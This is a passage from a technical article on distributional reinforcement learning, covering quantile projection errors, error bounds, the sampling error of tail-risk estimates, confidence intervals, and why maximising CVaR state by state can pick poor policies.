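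The quantile agent's estimate of the mean is also wrong. An expected-value agent would not enter the chain for a payment of 100, since the average loss is 200. A quantile agent with K = 200 would enter for any positive payment, even if it were maximising only the mean. Rowland and colleagues prove this weakness using an example with a rare gain, where one action pays 1 with probability 1/(4K) and the other always pays 1/(8K). The first has twice the mean, but the quantile method values it at 0 and picks the second.

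One check that takes little computation is to learn the mean separately with the ordinary Bellman equation and compare it with the average of the stored quantiles. In the chain, the mean would be −200 and the average of the quantiles would be 0. A large gap means that the projection has distorted the distribution, but a small gap doesn't rule out distortion, because missing gains and missing losses can cancel.

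Training on more experience does not recover the loss. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proved that the sample-based form of the quantile method converges with probability 1 to the fixed points of the corresponding exact procedures. For the chain with 200 quantiles, the exact procedure ends at 0.

IQN draws its quantile levels at random, so it has no fixed lowest level, but it can still miss a rare loss. At the last step of the chain, even a perfectly trained network would output the loss only at levels below 0.2%, and about 94% of sets of 32 random levels contain none that low. Rowland and colleagues left the analysis of IQN to future work.

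### What the error bounds guarantee

Since neither method's statistics are Bellman closed, Rowland and colleagues define a weaker property. A set of K statistics, together with its imputation step, is ε-approximately Bellman closed for a class of environments if, at every state and action and for every policy,

(1/K) × the sum over k of |true value of statistic k − learned value of statistic k| ≤ ε

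For rewards between −R and R, they prove this for the categorical method with

ε = γ / (2(1 − γ)(K − 1))

when the grid covers the whole range of returns, and for the quantile method with

ε = 2R(5 − 2γ) / ((1 − γ)²K)

In the categorical case the statistics are close to cumulative probabilities and lie between 0 and 1. In the quantile case they are returns.

Marthe and colleagues bound the error of a risk measure directly, for H steps without discounting. If the return lies in an interval of length Δ, one quantile projection moves the distribution by at most Δ/(2N) in Wasserstein distance, where N is their symbol for the number of quantiles. The Bellman update does not enlarge an existing error, so H steps add up to at most HΔ/(2N). To get from the distribution to the risk measure, they multiply by a constant L, the most that the measure can change per unit of Wasserstein distance:

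error ≤ L × H × Δ / (2N)

For CVaR at level α, L is 1/α, because the whole error may lie in the worst share α of outcomes.

| Guarantee | Setting | Error allowed | Range of the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical, average over statistics | γ = 0.9, K = 51 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Categorical, average over statistics | γ = 0.99, K = 51 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Quantile, average over statistics | γ = 0.9, K = 200, R = 1 | 3.2 | 20 |
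| Quantile, average over statistics | γ = 0.99, K = 200, R = 1 | 302 | 200 |
| Quantile, mean | H = 100, Δ = 100, N = 200 | 25 | 100 |
| Quantile, CVaR at 10% | H = 100, Δ = 100, N = 200 | 250 | 100 |
| Quantile, CVaR at 1% | H = 100, Δ = 100, N = 200 | 2,500 | 100 |

An allowed error of 2,500 on a range of 100 guarantees nothing. To bring it down to 1, the agent would need 500,000 quantiles.

Some of this comes from loose proofs. Applying the argument of Marthe and colleagues to the discounted case gives R(2 − γ)/((1 − γ)²K) for the quantile method, which lowers the bound from 302 to 50.5, still a quarter of the range. The factor 1/α, however, can be exact. In the 100-step chain with 200 quantiles, the Wasserstein error is 200 and lies entirely in the worst 20% of outcomes. CVaR at 20% is therefore wrong by 200/0.2 = 1,000, the maximum possible with this factor.

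The first two guarantees concern the average over all statistics, and a tail contributes little to an average. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding quantiles moves the outermost levels closer to 0 and 1, while each of the K quantiles carries only 1/K of the probability. With K = 200, an error of 100 in the lowest stored value adds 0.5 to the average error. In the chain, the average error over the 200 quantiles is 195, about 0.2% of the possible range of −100,000 to 0, even though the agent has missed every loss.

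All of these guarantees also require bounded returns. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) extends the analysis of the estimated mean to unbounded rewards. If the rewards' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the error still shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log K)/K, but it can shrink more slowly if the tails are heavier.

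Marthe and colleagues measured the errors on a chain of 70 steps, each paying 0 or 1 with equal probability, using 1,000 quantiles. The Wasserstein error was about half the theoretical limit. For CVaR at 10% and 25%, they divided the bound by five and found that the measured errors grew quadratically with the number of steps, as the bound does. The undivided bound for CVaR at 10% is 24.5 after 70 steps, so the actual error would be near 5, compared with a true CVaR of about 27.7. This is a considerable error for 1,000 quantiles on a simple problem. They also searched for an environment that reaches the bound. They could make every projection as bad as the theory allows, but the total error still fell short, and they concluded that the bound is probably never reached exactly.

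This experiment uses rewards of 0 or 1 with equal odds, so it includes no rare events. It measures how small rounding errors build up, but doesn't test whether the stored distribution preserves a loss near the lowest stored level.

### A single quantile can stay wrong for every K

One statistic can be badly wrong even when the average error shrinks as K grows. Rowland and colleagues prove in Lemma C.2 that the largest error among the stored quantiles does not tend to 0 if the environment may change with K. In their example, K is odd, and a start state leads to x₁ slightly less than half the time and to x₂ otherwise. The reward is usually +1 at x₁ and −1 at x₂, but each state gives a reward of 0 with a probability just below 1/(2K).

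The projection deletes the zeros at both states, so in the learned distributions x₁ always yields +1 and x₂ always yields −1. Since x₂ is slightly more likely, the learned median at the start is −γ. The −1 actually occurs slightly less than half the time, because of the zeros, and the true median is 0. Increasing K doesn't help, because making the zeros rarer gives another such environment for the new K.

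The same construction can also produce a wrong quantile in the tail. Suppose a start state leads to A with probability 9.9% and to B otherwise. A always returns −100, and B returns −100 with probability 0.2% and 0 otherwise. With K = 205, the agent stores the 10% quantile, but its lowest stored level is about 0.24%. The loss at B is rarer than that, so the agent drops it. The true chance of −100 from the start is 10.08%, which makes the true 10% quantile −100. The agent calculates this chance as 9.9% and stores a 10% quantile of 0.

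CVaR at 10% is much less affected, because a small shift in probability can change a quantile abruptly but changes CVaR only gradually. Its true value is −100, and its value in the learned distribution is −97.6. The bound of Marthe and colleagues shows that if α, the number of steps and the range of returns stay fixed, the error in CVaR tends to 0 as the number of quantiles grows, whatever the environment. A builder who has to set a limit on risk therefore has a reason to use CVaR instead of a single quantile, although the number of quantiles needed may be impractical.

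The categorical method has a similar limitation. Rowland and colleagues construct two reward distributions that are identical after projection but lead to different true values of one stored statistic a step earlier. At γ = 0.8, the true values are 0 and 0.1, so the agent's estimate must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases, however fine the grid.

These results let the environment get harder as K grows, but a builder usually faces one fixed environment. There, a loss with a given probability per step enters the stored distribution once K is large enough for that probability to exceed 1/(2K). Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, bound the worst error over all quantiles in terms of K and the smoothness of the return distribution. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*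 (2026), this error also vanishes as K grows, under the paper's assumptions.

Such smoothness conditions can exclude the cases that matter most for safety. Cheng and Zhang, for example, assume that rewards have a continuous probability density that is positive everywhere inside their range. A reward that is either 0 or −1,000 has no such density.

### When the stored values are not possible outcomes

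The quantile method can treat its stored values as outcomes because K equally likely outcomes at those values have the right quantiles. This does not work for other statistics. Rowland and colleagues discovered the problem with expectiles, which relate to the mean as quantiles relate to the median. The expectile at level τ is the value e for which

τ × E[amount by which Z exceeds e] = (1 − τ) × E[amount by which Z falls short of e]

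The expectile at τ = 1/2 is the mean. Unlike a quantile, an expectile depends on how large the losses are, so it seems well suited to tail risk.

Suppose a return is 0 or −100 with equal probability and the agent stores the expectiles at levels 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which are about −83.3, −50 and −16.7. A naive agent treats these three numbers as equally likely outcomes and computes their expectiles for the state one step earlier. Even if nothing happens in that step, the lowest value moves from −83.3 to about −69. Each further step reduces the outer values' distance from the mean to 4/7 of its previous size, so after ten steps all three values are within 0.13 of −50. The stored values then represent an almost certain loss of 50, although the true distribution has not changed.

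A proper imputation step fixes this. The agent searches for a set of outcomes whose expectiles match the stored values, then updates those outcomes instead. In this example, 0 and −100 with equal probability would match, and the expectiles would stay the same at every step.

Rowland and colleagues tested both versions on a chain of length 15. Each move forward succeeds 95% of the time. A failed move sends the agent back to the start with a reward of −1, and reaching the end gives a reward of +1. They trained each version for 30,000 steps with up to nine expectiles and compared the results with 1,000 simulated runs. The naive version collapsed, and its error grew with both the distance from the goal and the number of expectiles. The error stayed fairly low throughout with imputation. Failed moves are common in this environment, so the test does not show how well expectiles preserve a one-in-a-thousand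 loss.

Imputation also takes more computation, because the agent must solve a small numerical problem for every target. The Atari agent used 11 expectiles, and spreading this work over several processors kept its training time comparable to that of QR-DQN.

A milder form of the same mistake occurs in the standard quantile agents. *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024) notes that both QR-DQN and IQN train with the quantile Huber loss. This loss is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold κ and linear above it. Large errors therefore pull the stored value towards a quantile, while small ones pull it towards an expectile. The agent still treats the stored value as an outcome. On the 15-step chain, with κ = 1, Rowland and colleagues found that an imputation step greatly reduced the error this causes.

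How much this matters depends on the units of reward. For the toll-free shortcut with K = 200, the tenth-lowest stored value estimates the 4.75% quantile, which is actually −100. With κ = 1, the Huber loss gives −99.05, which is close enough for most purposes. If the builder divides all rewards by 100 to make training easier, the crash becomes −1 and every error falls within the quadratic region of the Huber loss. The stored value is then about −0.51, or −51 in the original units, which is about half the true loss.

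Scaling the rewards back up or lowering κ reduces this bias, but it also makes the loss behave more like the plain quantile loss, whose gradient stays constant however small the error becomes. Dabney and colleagues introduced the Huber version because they suspected that this constant gradient would limit the performance of neural networks. Agents built specifically to control risk also use the Huber version, including the one in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025).

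## How accurately tail quantiles are learned from data

Besides projection error, an agent that learns from experience also has sampling error, because it has to estimate the tail from the few bad outcomes it happens to observe.

### The standard error of a quantile

Suppose an agent observes n independent returns and uses their τ-quantile as its estimate. If the return has a density f that is positive at the true quantile q, the variance of the estimate for large n is approximately

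τ(1 − τ) / (n f(q)²)

The numerator reflects random variation in the share of observed returns that fall below q. Dividing by the squared density converts an error in that share into an error in the return. Where returns are sparse, a small error in the share becomes a large error in the return. Towards the tail, the numerator shrinks, but the density usually shrinks faster.

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard error of a quantile estimated from n episodes is 1.25σ/√n at the median and 3.73σ/√n at the 1% quantile. Estimating the 1% quantile as precisely as the median therefore takes about nine times as many episodes. The difference is much larger for heavy-tailed distributions such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a common model of financial returns. The table gives each standard error as a multiple of the one at the median.

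| Quantile | Normal | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 7.5 | 81 |

The formula doesn't apply to the toll-free shortcut, which returns only 0 or −100. Its 5% quantile is −100, but the sample quantile is −100 only if at least 5% of the observed trips crashed, which happens about half the time in a large sample, however large. CVaR at 10% is easier to estimate. As long as no more than 10% of the observed trips crashed, the estimate is −1,000 times the observed crash rate, so after 1,000 trips it has a standard error of about 7 around the true value of −50.

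Extreme value theory partly addresses this problem. For many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale parameter and a shape parameter ξ (larger for heavier tails). If 50 of 1,000 returns fall below −40 and the fitted scale is 10, the estimated 0.1% quantile is about −79 for ξ = 0 and −114 for ξ = 0.3. With 50 losses, the standard error of ξ is between 0.1 and 0.2, so these two values are hard to distinguish from the data. The method also extrapolates from observed losses, so if these all came from traffic delays, the estimates won't reflect the risk of a crash.

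### Why the lowest values learn slowly

Quantile temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for complete returns. After a reward r and a move to state x′, it compares each stored value θᵢ with the K values r + γθⱼ(x′). Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

θᵢ ← θᵢ + step size × (τᵢ − share of those K values below θᵢ)

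The lowest of the shortcut's 200 values, at level 0.25%, starts at 0. The step size is 1, and the values for the icy and dry roads are already correct. Each dry trip raises the lowest value by 0.0025, and each icy trip lowers it by 0.4975 because half the values for the icy road are −100. It falls by 0.0475 per trip on average, so it takes about 2,100 trips to reach −100.

The update depends on how many values lie below θᵢ but not on how far below. If a crash caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, learning it would take ten times as long. Rarer losses also take longer to learn. A loss of 100 with a probability of 0.3%, just above the lowest quantile level, would move the estimate by only 0.0005 per trip on average, so learning it would take 200,000 trips. A larger step size speeds this up but makes all the estimates noisier.

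A flat training curve for the lowest quantile is weak evidence that the estimate is correct, because errors in the tail fade slowly and the estimate fluctuates little. Near the correct value, the average correction for a given error is proportional to the density of returns there. For normally distributed returns and a small constant step size, an error at the 1% quantile therefore takes 15 times as long to fade as one at the median. The random fluctuations at the 1% quantile are also about a quarter smaller, since most updates are tiny steps upwards.

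### Crossed quantiles and a remedy for the mean

In *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained a quantile learner on a chain of six states whose final reward came from a mixture of normal distributions. After 10,000 steps, the quantile estimates fitted well near the peaks but poorly in the tails and in the sparse region between peaks. The formula predicts a poor fit in both places because the density is low there.

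In these regions the values were also more often out of order, with a higher quantile below a lower one. This quantile crossing can happen because QR-DQN learns each level as a separate output and does not enforce their order. Crossing directly affects CVaR. Suppose the three lowest of 200 levels have outputs of −70, −85 and −95, in order of level, and all other outputs are higher. CVaR at 1% is −77.5 if the agent averages the outputs for the two lowest levels, but −90 if it sorts the outputs first.

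Sorting the estimated quantiles takes little computation and never increases the average error, because the true quantiles are in order. It can't correct values that are all too high. Kuang and colleagues argue that networks that enforce the order by design may still produce values that are consistently too high or too low. They also discuss "tail unrealization", in which the extreme values are unstable because the data contain too few tail outcomes.

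Their main analysis concerns the estimated mean, whose error they split into three parts:

1. the average of the stored values minus the average target in the replay buffer (the agent's store of past transitions);
2. the average target in the buffer minus the average target under the true transition probabilities;
3. the average target under the true probabilities minus the true mean.

Suppose the buffer holds 100 shortcut trips, six of them icy instead of the expected ten, and the estimates for both roads are correct. The average target is then −3 instead of −5, so the second part is +2. If the network's values average −2.5, the first part is +0.5.

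Kuang and colleagues attribute the third part to storing the distribution with a limited number of quantiles, and argue that it disappears with enough of them. But by the ordinary Bellman equation, it equals γ times the average error at the next state, so it also includes sampling errors from that state, which more quantiles can't remove.

Their remedy estimates the mean by a regression on the stored values instead of a plain average. The regression models each value as the mean plus terms that depend on the corresponding quantile of a normal distribution, and it gives less weight to values expected to be noisy. In the Atari experiments, they assumed that the highest and lowest 10% of values had 1.5 times the error variance of the rest. If that were right and the errors were independent, the simplest version of the regression would reduce the variance of the estimated mean by only about 3%.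 If the tail values instead had ten times the error variance of the rest, the same weights would reduce it by about 31%.

In six simulated robot-control tasks, with five training runs each, the agent had higher and steadier learning curves with the remedy than without it. On Atari games, agents with the remedy also learned faster than QR-DQN early in training, but the gains for IQN were smaller. All of these curves show average scores, not how accurately the tail was learned.

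Kuang and colleagues compared learned quantiles with simulated runs in FrozenLake, a small gridworld with slippery ice. After 150,000 training steps, the remedy brought the learned mean and distribution closer to the simulated ones. In this test, however, it gave less weight to the quantiles between 45% and 55%, where they knew returns were sparse, rather than to the tails. The remedy also affects only which actions the agent chooses. Updates still use the raw stored values, so under a fixed policy an agent would learn the same tail with or without it.

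### How much data the 2026 theory requires

Three papers from 2026 analyse the sampling error of the stored quantiles themselves. Cheng and colleagues assume a simulator that provides n independent samples of the reward and next state for every state and action. They build a model from these samples and solve the quantile form of the Bellman equation in it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all states and quantiles is at most

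C × √(K log(6SK/δ) / n)

where S is the number of states and C depends on the environment. The error is relative to what the quantile method would learn with unlimited data, not to the true return. Ten times as many quantiles need roughly ten times as many samples to keep the same bound. In a simulation with two states, the error did shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but going from 20 to 100 quantiles made little difference.

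Cheng and Zhang, in their paper on minimax rates, show when the number of quantiles, K, affects the error. If the reward density stays above a positive level over the whole range of rewards, the 1/√n rate holds for any K, even for the worst quantile. If the density falls to 0 at the ends of the range, the result depends on how the errors are combined. The paper uses Wasserstein distances of order p, where p = 1 is the average error, larger p gives more weight to large errors, and p = ∞ counts only the largest. Up to p = 2, the rate still doesn't depend on K. Above that, the bound grows in proportion to K^(1/2 − 1/p), so going from 20 to 2,000 quantiles multiplies it by about 3 at p = 4 and by 10 at p = ∞. Cheng and Zhang also construct an environment in which the error grows this fast for p above 2, apart from logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the growth in general.

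A factor of √K can come from the variance formula. In many thin tails, the density at the τ-quantile is roughly proportional to τ for small τ, so the standard error is about 1/√(τn). At the lowest stored level, τ = 1/(2K), this is √(2K/n).

A model built from single steps can estimate some tails with far less data than complete episodes would require. Suppose an episode has ten independent steps, each of which loses 1 with probability 30%. The chance of losing at least 9 in total is about 1 in 7,000, so 100 episodes will almost certainly include no such case. But they contain 1,000 individual steps, enough to estimate the 30% probability with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The chance of losing at least 9, calculated from that estimate, has a relative error of roughly 40%.

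This works because the disaster consists of common events that the agent has seen many times. It doesn't help with a single event that happens once in 7,000 episodes. A builder therefore needs to know whether the feared loss would accumulate from ordinary setbacks or come from one rare event.

### What the confidence intervals cover

Cheng and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of quantiles, the errors in the stored values become normally distributed as n grows. This yields confidence intervals for averages of smooth functions of the return. In their two-state simulation, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value 83% to 86% of the time at n = 10 and 93% to 95% at n = 100. The function they tested depends on the whole distribution, so these figures don't show how well the intervals work for a 1% quantile.

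Their guarantee for finite samples is far weaker than the simulation suggests. The bound on the distance from a normal distribution is of order K^(13/4)/n^(1/4). Even with only K = 20 quantiles, and ignoring constants and logarithms, n would have to exceed about 8 × 10¹⁶ before the bound guaranteed anything.

In their work on online inference, Cheng and Zhang give two methods for constructing intervals while the data arrive. The intervals apply to any weighted sum of stored values, including a single quantile, or CVaR when it is computed as the average of the lowest values.

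The first method runs ordinary quantile temporal-difference learning and averages the estimates over time. It calculates confidence intervals from how much the running average has moved, without estimating the variance separately. The intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. Their coverage is correct only in the limit of large T, and only if the builder fixes T in advance. The guarantee does not hold if someone watches the intervals and stops when the result looks safe.

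The second method allows such monitoring. For every candidate set of quantiles, it places imaginary bets that tend to make money if the candidate violates the Bellman equation. If the winnings multiply the initial stake by 2/α (40 times, for 95% confidence), the method rejects the candidate. Bets against the correct candidate are fair, so with a probability of at least 95% the method never rejects it. Allowing monitoring slows the rate slightly, to √(log log T / T), which Cheng and Zhang prove no method valid at all times can generally improve. The method also needs a lot of computation. With 100 states and 200 quantiles, it has to search over candidates that each consist of 20,000 numbers.

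These intervals cover the projected quantile, which the quantile method would learn from unlimited data, rather than the true return quantile. In the 100-step chain with 200 quantiles, the projected quantile is 0 at every level, although the true CVaR at 10% is −1,186. The chain as described violates the assumptions, but mild discounting and slight smoothing of the rewards would fix that without restoring the missing losses. The intervals would then narrow around a value near 0.

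One could widen the intervals to allow for projection error, using the bound on this error from Cheng and colleagues. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and K = 200, this would add at least 25 to each side. The bound is 1/(1 − γ), here 100, times the largest change in the true quantile over any range of levels of width 1/(2K). Their assumptions imply that returns extend over the whole range from 0 to 100, so the quantile must change by at least 100/(2K) = 0.25 over at least one such range of levels.

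The theory also differs from deep agents in several ways:

| Assumption | Typical deep agent |
|---|---|
| Separate stored values for each of finitely many states | One network for all states, so an update for one state changes others |
| A fixed policy | A policy that changes along with the estimates |
| Repeated samples for every state and action, or regular visits to every state | Data mainly from where the policy goes, including old transitions |
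| Bounded rewards with a positive density throughout their range | Rewards that often take a few separate values, such as 0 and −1,000 |
| For the first online method, shrinking steps on the plain quantile loss | Adaptive step sizes, often with the Huber loss |

The density assumption can fail even for an agent that stores a separate entry for every state. The stronger version, which requires the density to be bounded away from 0, excludes even smooth reward distributions whose extreme values are rare.

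*Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond tables by studying categorical distributions whose cumulative probabilities are linear functions of a state's features. It finds that the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the grid size K once K is at least 1/(1 − γ). However, its error measure weights each state by how often the policy visits it. If the agent spends one step in 10,000 in a dangerous state and its distribution there is wrong by 50, the total error is only 0.5 when all other states are correct. The method also allows negative probabilities, which would make a CVaR calculation meaningless unless the builder corrected them first.

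### Narrow distributions in unfamiliar states

All of these error estimates require data from the state in question. The width of the learned distribution cannot replace them, because it reflects randomness in the environment. After a million trips on the icy road, the correct distribution is still half −100 and half 0. In a state the agent has never visited, the learned distribution can be very narrow. A table may still contain its initial value of 0 at every quantile level. A network extrapolates from other states, so if it was trained only on summer roads, where every trip returned between −1 and 0, it may predict the same narrow range for ice.

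Some exploration methods nevertheless use the width of the learned distribution to find unfamiliar states. Kuang and colleagues tested one such method, which adds a bonus for high variance and reduces the bonus over time so that ordinary randomness doesn't dominate. Their variance estimate improved scores in some hard-to-explore games. But the bonus doesn't encourage an agent to investigate a state with a narrow predicted distribution, even if no data supports the prediction.

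An agent that takes the shortcut thirty times without a crash learns a CVaR at 10% of 0. But a road with a 9.5% crash probability, and so a true CVaR at 10% of −95, would still produce thirty crash-free trips 5% of the time. The agent would need 598 crash-free trips in a row to show with 95% confidence that the CVaR is no worse than −5, and repeatedly replaying the original thirty adds no evidence.

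A common way to estimate how much an agent doesn't know is to train several networks, each on a different random resample of the data, and measure how much their predictions differ. This multiplies the training compute by the number of networks. It also fails in this example, because every resample of thirty clean trips contains only clean trips, so all the networks can predict 0. Different initial weights may make their predictions differ in unfamiliar states, but this isn't guaranteed.

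Information about losses absent from the data has to come from elsewhere. A builder could, for example, treat every crash probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first trip. After thirty clean trips, Bayes' rule gives a crash probability of 1/32, or about 3%, on the next trip. With a loss of 100 per crash, the CVaR at 10% becomes about −31 instead of 0. The builder also has to supply the loss of 100, because none of the thirty trips included a crash.

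## Why choosing the least risky action at each step can raise total risk

An agent that knows the exact return distribution of every action in every state still needs a rule for choosing actions. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest CVaR in the current state. The robotics paper *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) describes earlier agents that estimate risk measures from sampled quantiles and choose actions this way. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) lists risk-sensitive agents from 2018 to 2024 that are built on distributional learning.

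In IQN, the rule affects training as well as behaviour. Each training target depends on which action is assumed in the next state, and Dabney and colleagues use the action the rule would choose, not the one with the highest mean. The targets use that action's returns at quantile levels drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1. IQN therefore learns the full return distribution of its own risk-averse policy, and its predictions can be accurate even if the policy is bad.

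### An example in which the rule picks the worst policy

An agent's objective is to maximize CVaR at the 50% level, measured from the start. With probability 0.25 it enters state L, which gives a reward of −10. Otherwise it enters state G, where it chooses between two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0, while action b gives −3 with probability 0.25 and 5 with probability 0.75.

At G, the worst half of b's outcomes consists of −3 and 5 in equal parts, so b has a CVaR of 1. Action a has a CVaR of 0, so the rule selects b. But b is worse when CVaR is measured from the start. Out of 1,600 trips, 400 go to L and 1,200 to G. With b, 300 of the trips through G return −3 and 900 return 5. The worst 800 trips are 400 at −10, 300 at −3 and 100 at 5, which average −5.5. With a, the worst 800 are 400 at −10 and 400 at 0, which average −5.

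The rule uses the wrong risk level at G. Trips through L take up half of the worst 800, so only 400 of the 1,200 trips through G count towards the CVaR. The effective level at G is therefore one third instead of one half. At that level, b's CVaR is −1.

Action b has the better CVaR at G only for levels above 40%. If the chance of landing in L were 10% instead of 25%, the effective level at G would be about 44%, and b would be the right choice (−1.6 from the start, against −2 for a). This change would not affect either action's return distribution at G. The correct action depends on the probability of L, which the agent has already avoided by the time it reaches G, so no rule that uses only the return distributions at G can always be right.

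The rule can also be too cautious. Suppose L offers a choice between a certain return of −10 and a gamble that returns −12 or −4 with equal probability. The gamble's CVaR at 50% is −12, so an agent following the rule takes the certain −10. But every trip through L belongs to the worst half of all trips, so the effective level at L is 100%, where CVaR equals the mean. The gamble is therefore the better choice, because its mean is −8.

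| Action at L | Action at G | CVaR at 50% from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Certain −10 | b | −5.5 |
| Certain −10 | a | −5 |
| Gamble | b | −4.5 |
| Gamble | a | −4 |

The rule picks the first row, the worst of the four policies. An expected-value agent would take the gamble and b, so it would have a better CVaR than the agent that tries to maximise CVaR. Changing the level in the rule does not fix this, because choosing a at G requires a level below 40% and choosing the gamble at L requires a level above two thirds. Comparing predictions with actual returns would not reveal the mistake, because IQN would correctly predict a CVaR of −5.5 for the policy it follows.

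### Which statistics can be maximised state by state

Marthe and colleagues asked which statistics avoid this problem. They consider an idealised procedure that works backwards from the last step with exact distributions and picks, in each state, the action that maximises the statistic. They call a statistic Bellman optimizable if this procedure achieves the best value of any policy in every environment. (Bellman closedness concerns only the calculation of statistics for a fixed policy.)

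Their Theorem 2 covers statistics that are continuous in Wasserstein distance, meaning that a small change to the distribution changes the statistic only slightly. Without discounting, the only such statistics that are Bellman optimizable are the mean, exponential utility, and statistics that rank all distributions in the same order as one of these.

The proof begins with two properties that any Bellman optimizable statistic must have. The first, independence, is that mixing two distributions with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, must not reverse how the statistic ranks them. Otherwise the procedure would choose wrongly in an environment built so that the agent sometimes reaches the choice and otherwise gets the third distribution. The example with L and G is such an environment. CVaR at 50% ranks b above a, but the ranking reverses when each makes up 75% of a mixture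 with a guaranteed −10.

Choosing the action with the best 10% quantile at each step can also worsen the 10% quantile of the total return. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain return of −1 and a gamble that returns −10 with 15% probability and 0 otherwise. The certain return has the better 10% quantile, −1 compared with −10. But if the agent faces this choice only half the time and otherwise gets 0, the overall 10% quantile is −1 if it picks the certain return and 0 if it gambles, so the gamble is better.

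In the IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues note that people often violate independence, an axiom of decision theory, and that distortion risk measures, which average quantiles with chosen weights and include CVaR, rest on a different axiom. Ranking actions by such a measure is legitimate for a single choice. In a Markov decision process, however, each random transition mixes the return distributions of the possible next states, so an agent that chooses state by state constantly relies on independence.

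The second property, translation, requires that adding the same amount to every return never reverses a ranking. Otherwise the right action would depend on the rewards collected earlier. CVaR has this property, but the probability of a return above −50 does not. By that measure, a certain −40 is better than an even chance of 0 or −60. After an earlier loss of 20, the totals become a certain −60 or an even chance of −20 or −80, so the gamble is better.

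Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theorem implies that any continuous statistic with the independence property ranks distributions by E[f(Z)] for some utility function f. The remaining step is to find which utility functions also satisfy the translation property.

Take a gamble that pays 0 or h with equal probability, and let φ(h) be the certain payment that is exactly as good, so that f(φ(h)) is the average of f(0) and f(h). By translation, the two must remain equally good after adding any amount x to both:

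(f(x) + f(x + h)) / 2 = f(x + φ(h))

Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h to 0 gives

f″(x) = β f′(x), with β = 4φ″(0)

β is the same for every x. If β = 0, f is a straight line and the statistic ranks distributions by their mean. Otherwise f(x) = c₁ exp(βx) + c₂, which gives the same ranking as exponential utility with λ = β.

In the original example, where L always yields −10, exponential utility ranks a and b the same way at G as from the start. At λ = −0.1, b is better both at G (2.33 against 0) and from the start (−2.42 against −3.57). At λ = −1, a is better in both places, though by less than 0.001 from the start.

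Neither of the two remaining statistics requires a distributional agent. Marthe and colleagues conclude that learning the whole distribution does not extend the set of statistics that this kind of planning can optimise exactly. Exponential utility can be learned with one number per action, using a variant of Q-learning that they trace to Vivek Borkar:

Q ← (1/λ) log[(1 − η) exp(λQ) + η exp(λ(r + best Q in the next state))]

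Here η is the step size. Strong risk aversion makes the update noisy. For the shortcut at λ = −0.1, with η = 0.05 and an initial estimate of 0, a single crash lowers the estimate to −70, and each crash-free trip after that raises it by only about 0.5.

### Limits of the theorem

Exponential utility is no longer Bellman optimizable when returns are discounted. Suppose the driving agent reaches the choice between the shortcut and the long way ten steps into an episode, with γ = 0.9 and λ = −0.01. Measured from that point, the shortcut is worth −8.24 and the long way −6, so the state-by-state rule takes the long way. Measured from the start of the episode, discounting shrinks these returns to about 35% of their size. The crash then counts as only −34.9, and exponential utility reduces its penalty by a larger proportion than the loss itself shrinks. The shortcut is now better, at −2.06 against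 −2.09 for the long way. Among continuous statistics, only the mean remains Bellman optimizable with discounting.

The discount factor is therefore part of the attitude to risk. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives an example in which an agent on a grid commits to one of six targets with different delays and risks. It combines three objectives (the mean and exponential utility at two strengths) with two forms of discounting, and each of the six combinations has a different optimal target.

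The continuity condition excludes the worst possible return, because moving a tiny amount of probability to a disaster barely changes the distribution but can greatly lower its minimum. An agent can still maximise the worst possible return state by state using minimax dynamic programming, which gives each state the value of the action with the best worst case.

The minimum is also a counterexample to the independence property as printed in Marthe and colleagues' Lemma 2, which states that a strictly better distribution must remain strictly better after mixing. At G, the worst outcome of a is 0 and that of b is −3, so a is strictly better. From the start, the worst outcome is −10 with either action because L gives −10. Their appendix proves only that mixing cannot reverse the ranking, which is true for the minimum. This weaker property is enough for Theorem 2 because, for continuous statistics,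 the expected-utility theorem needs only that equally good distributions remain equally good after mixing.

The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses actions based only on the current state and the number of steps taken. If the state also includes the reward accumulated so far, the agent can optimise CVaR, but this takes more computation. The theorem shows that the usual rule is not guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment, but it may still do so in a particular one. It always does when the agent makes a single decision at the start, because it then compares return distributions for the whole episode.

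### Published examples and measured gaps

Lim and Malik showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that the usual rule can miss the best CVaR even when the best policy needs no memory. In their example, with numbers added here, an agent first has a 30% chance of winning 100, which ends the episode. If it doesn't win, it can either take a certain 1 or try again for another 30% chance of 100. The objective is CVaR at 60%.

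At the second stage, the gamble's CVaR at 60% is 0 because it loses 70% of the time, so an agent following the rule takes the certain 1, and its CVaR from the start is 1. If it gambled instead, it would end with nothing only 49% of the time, and that CVaR would rise to (0.49 × 0 + 0.11 × 100)/0.6, or about 18.3. The effective level at the second stage is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%.

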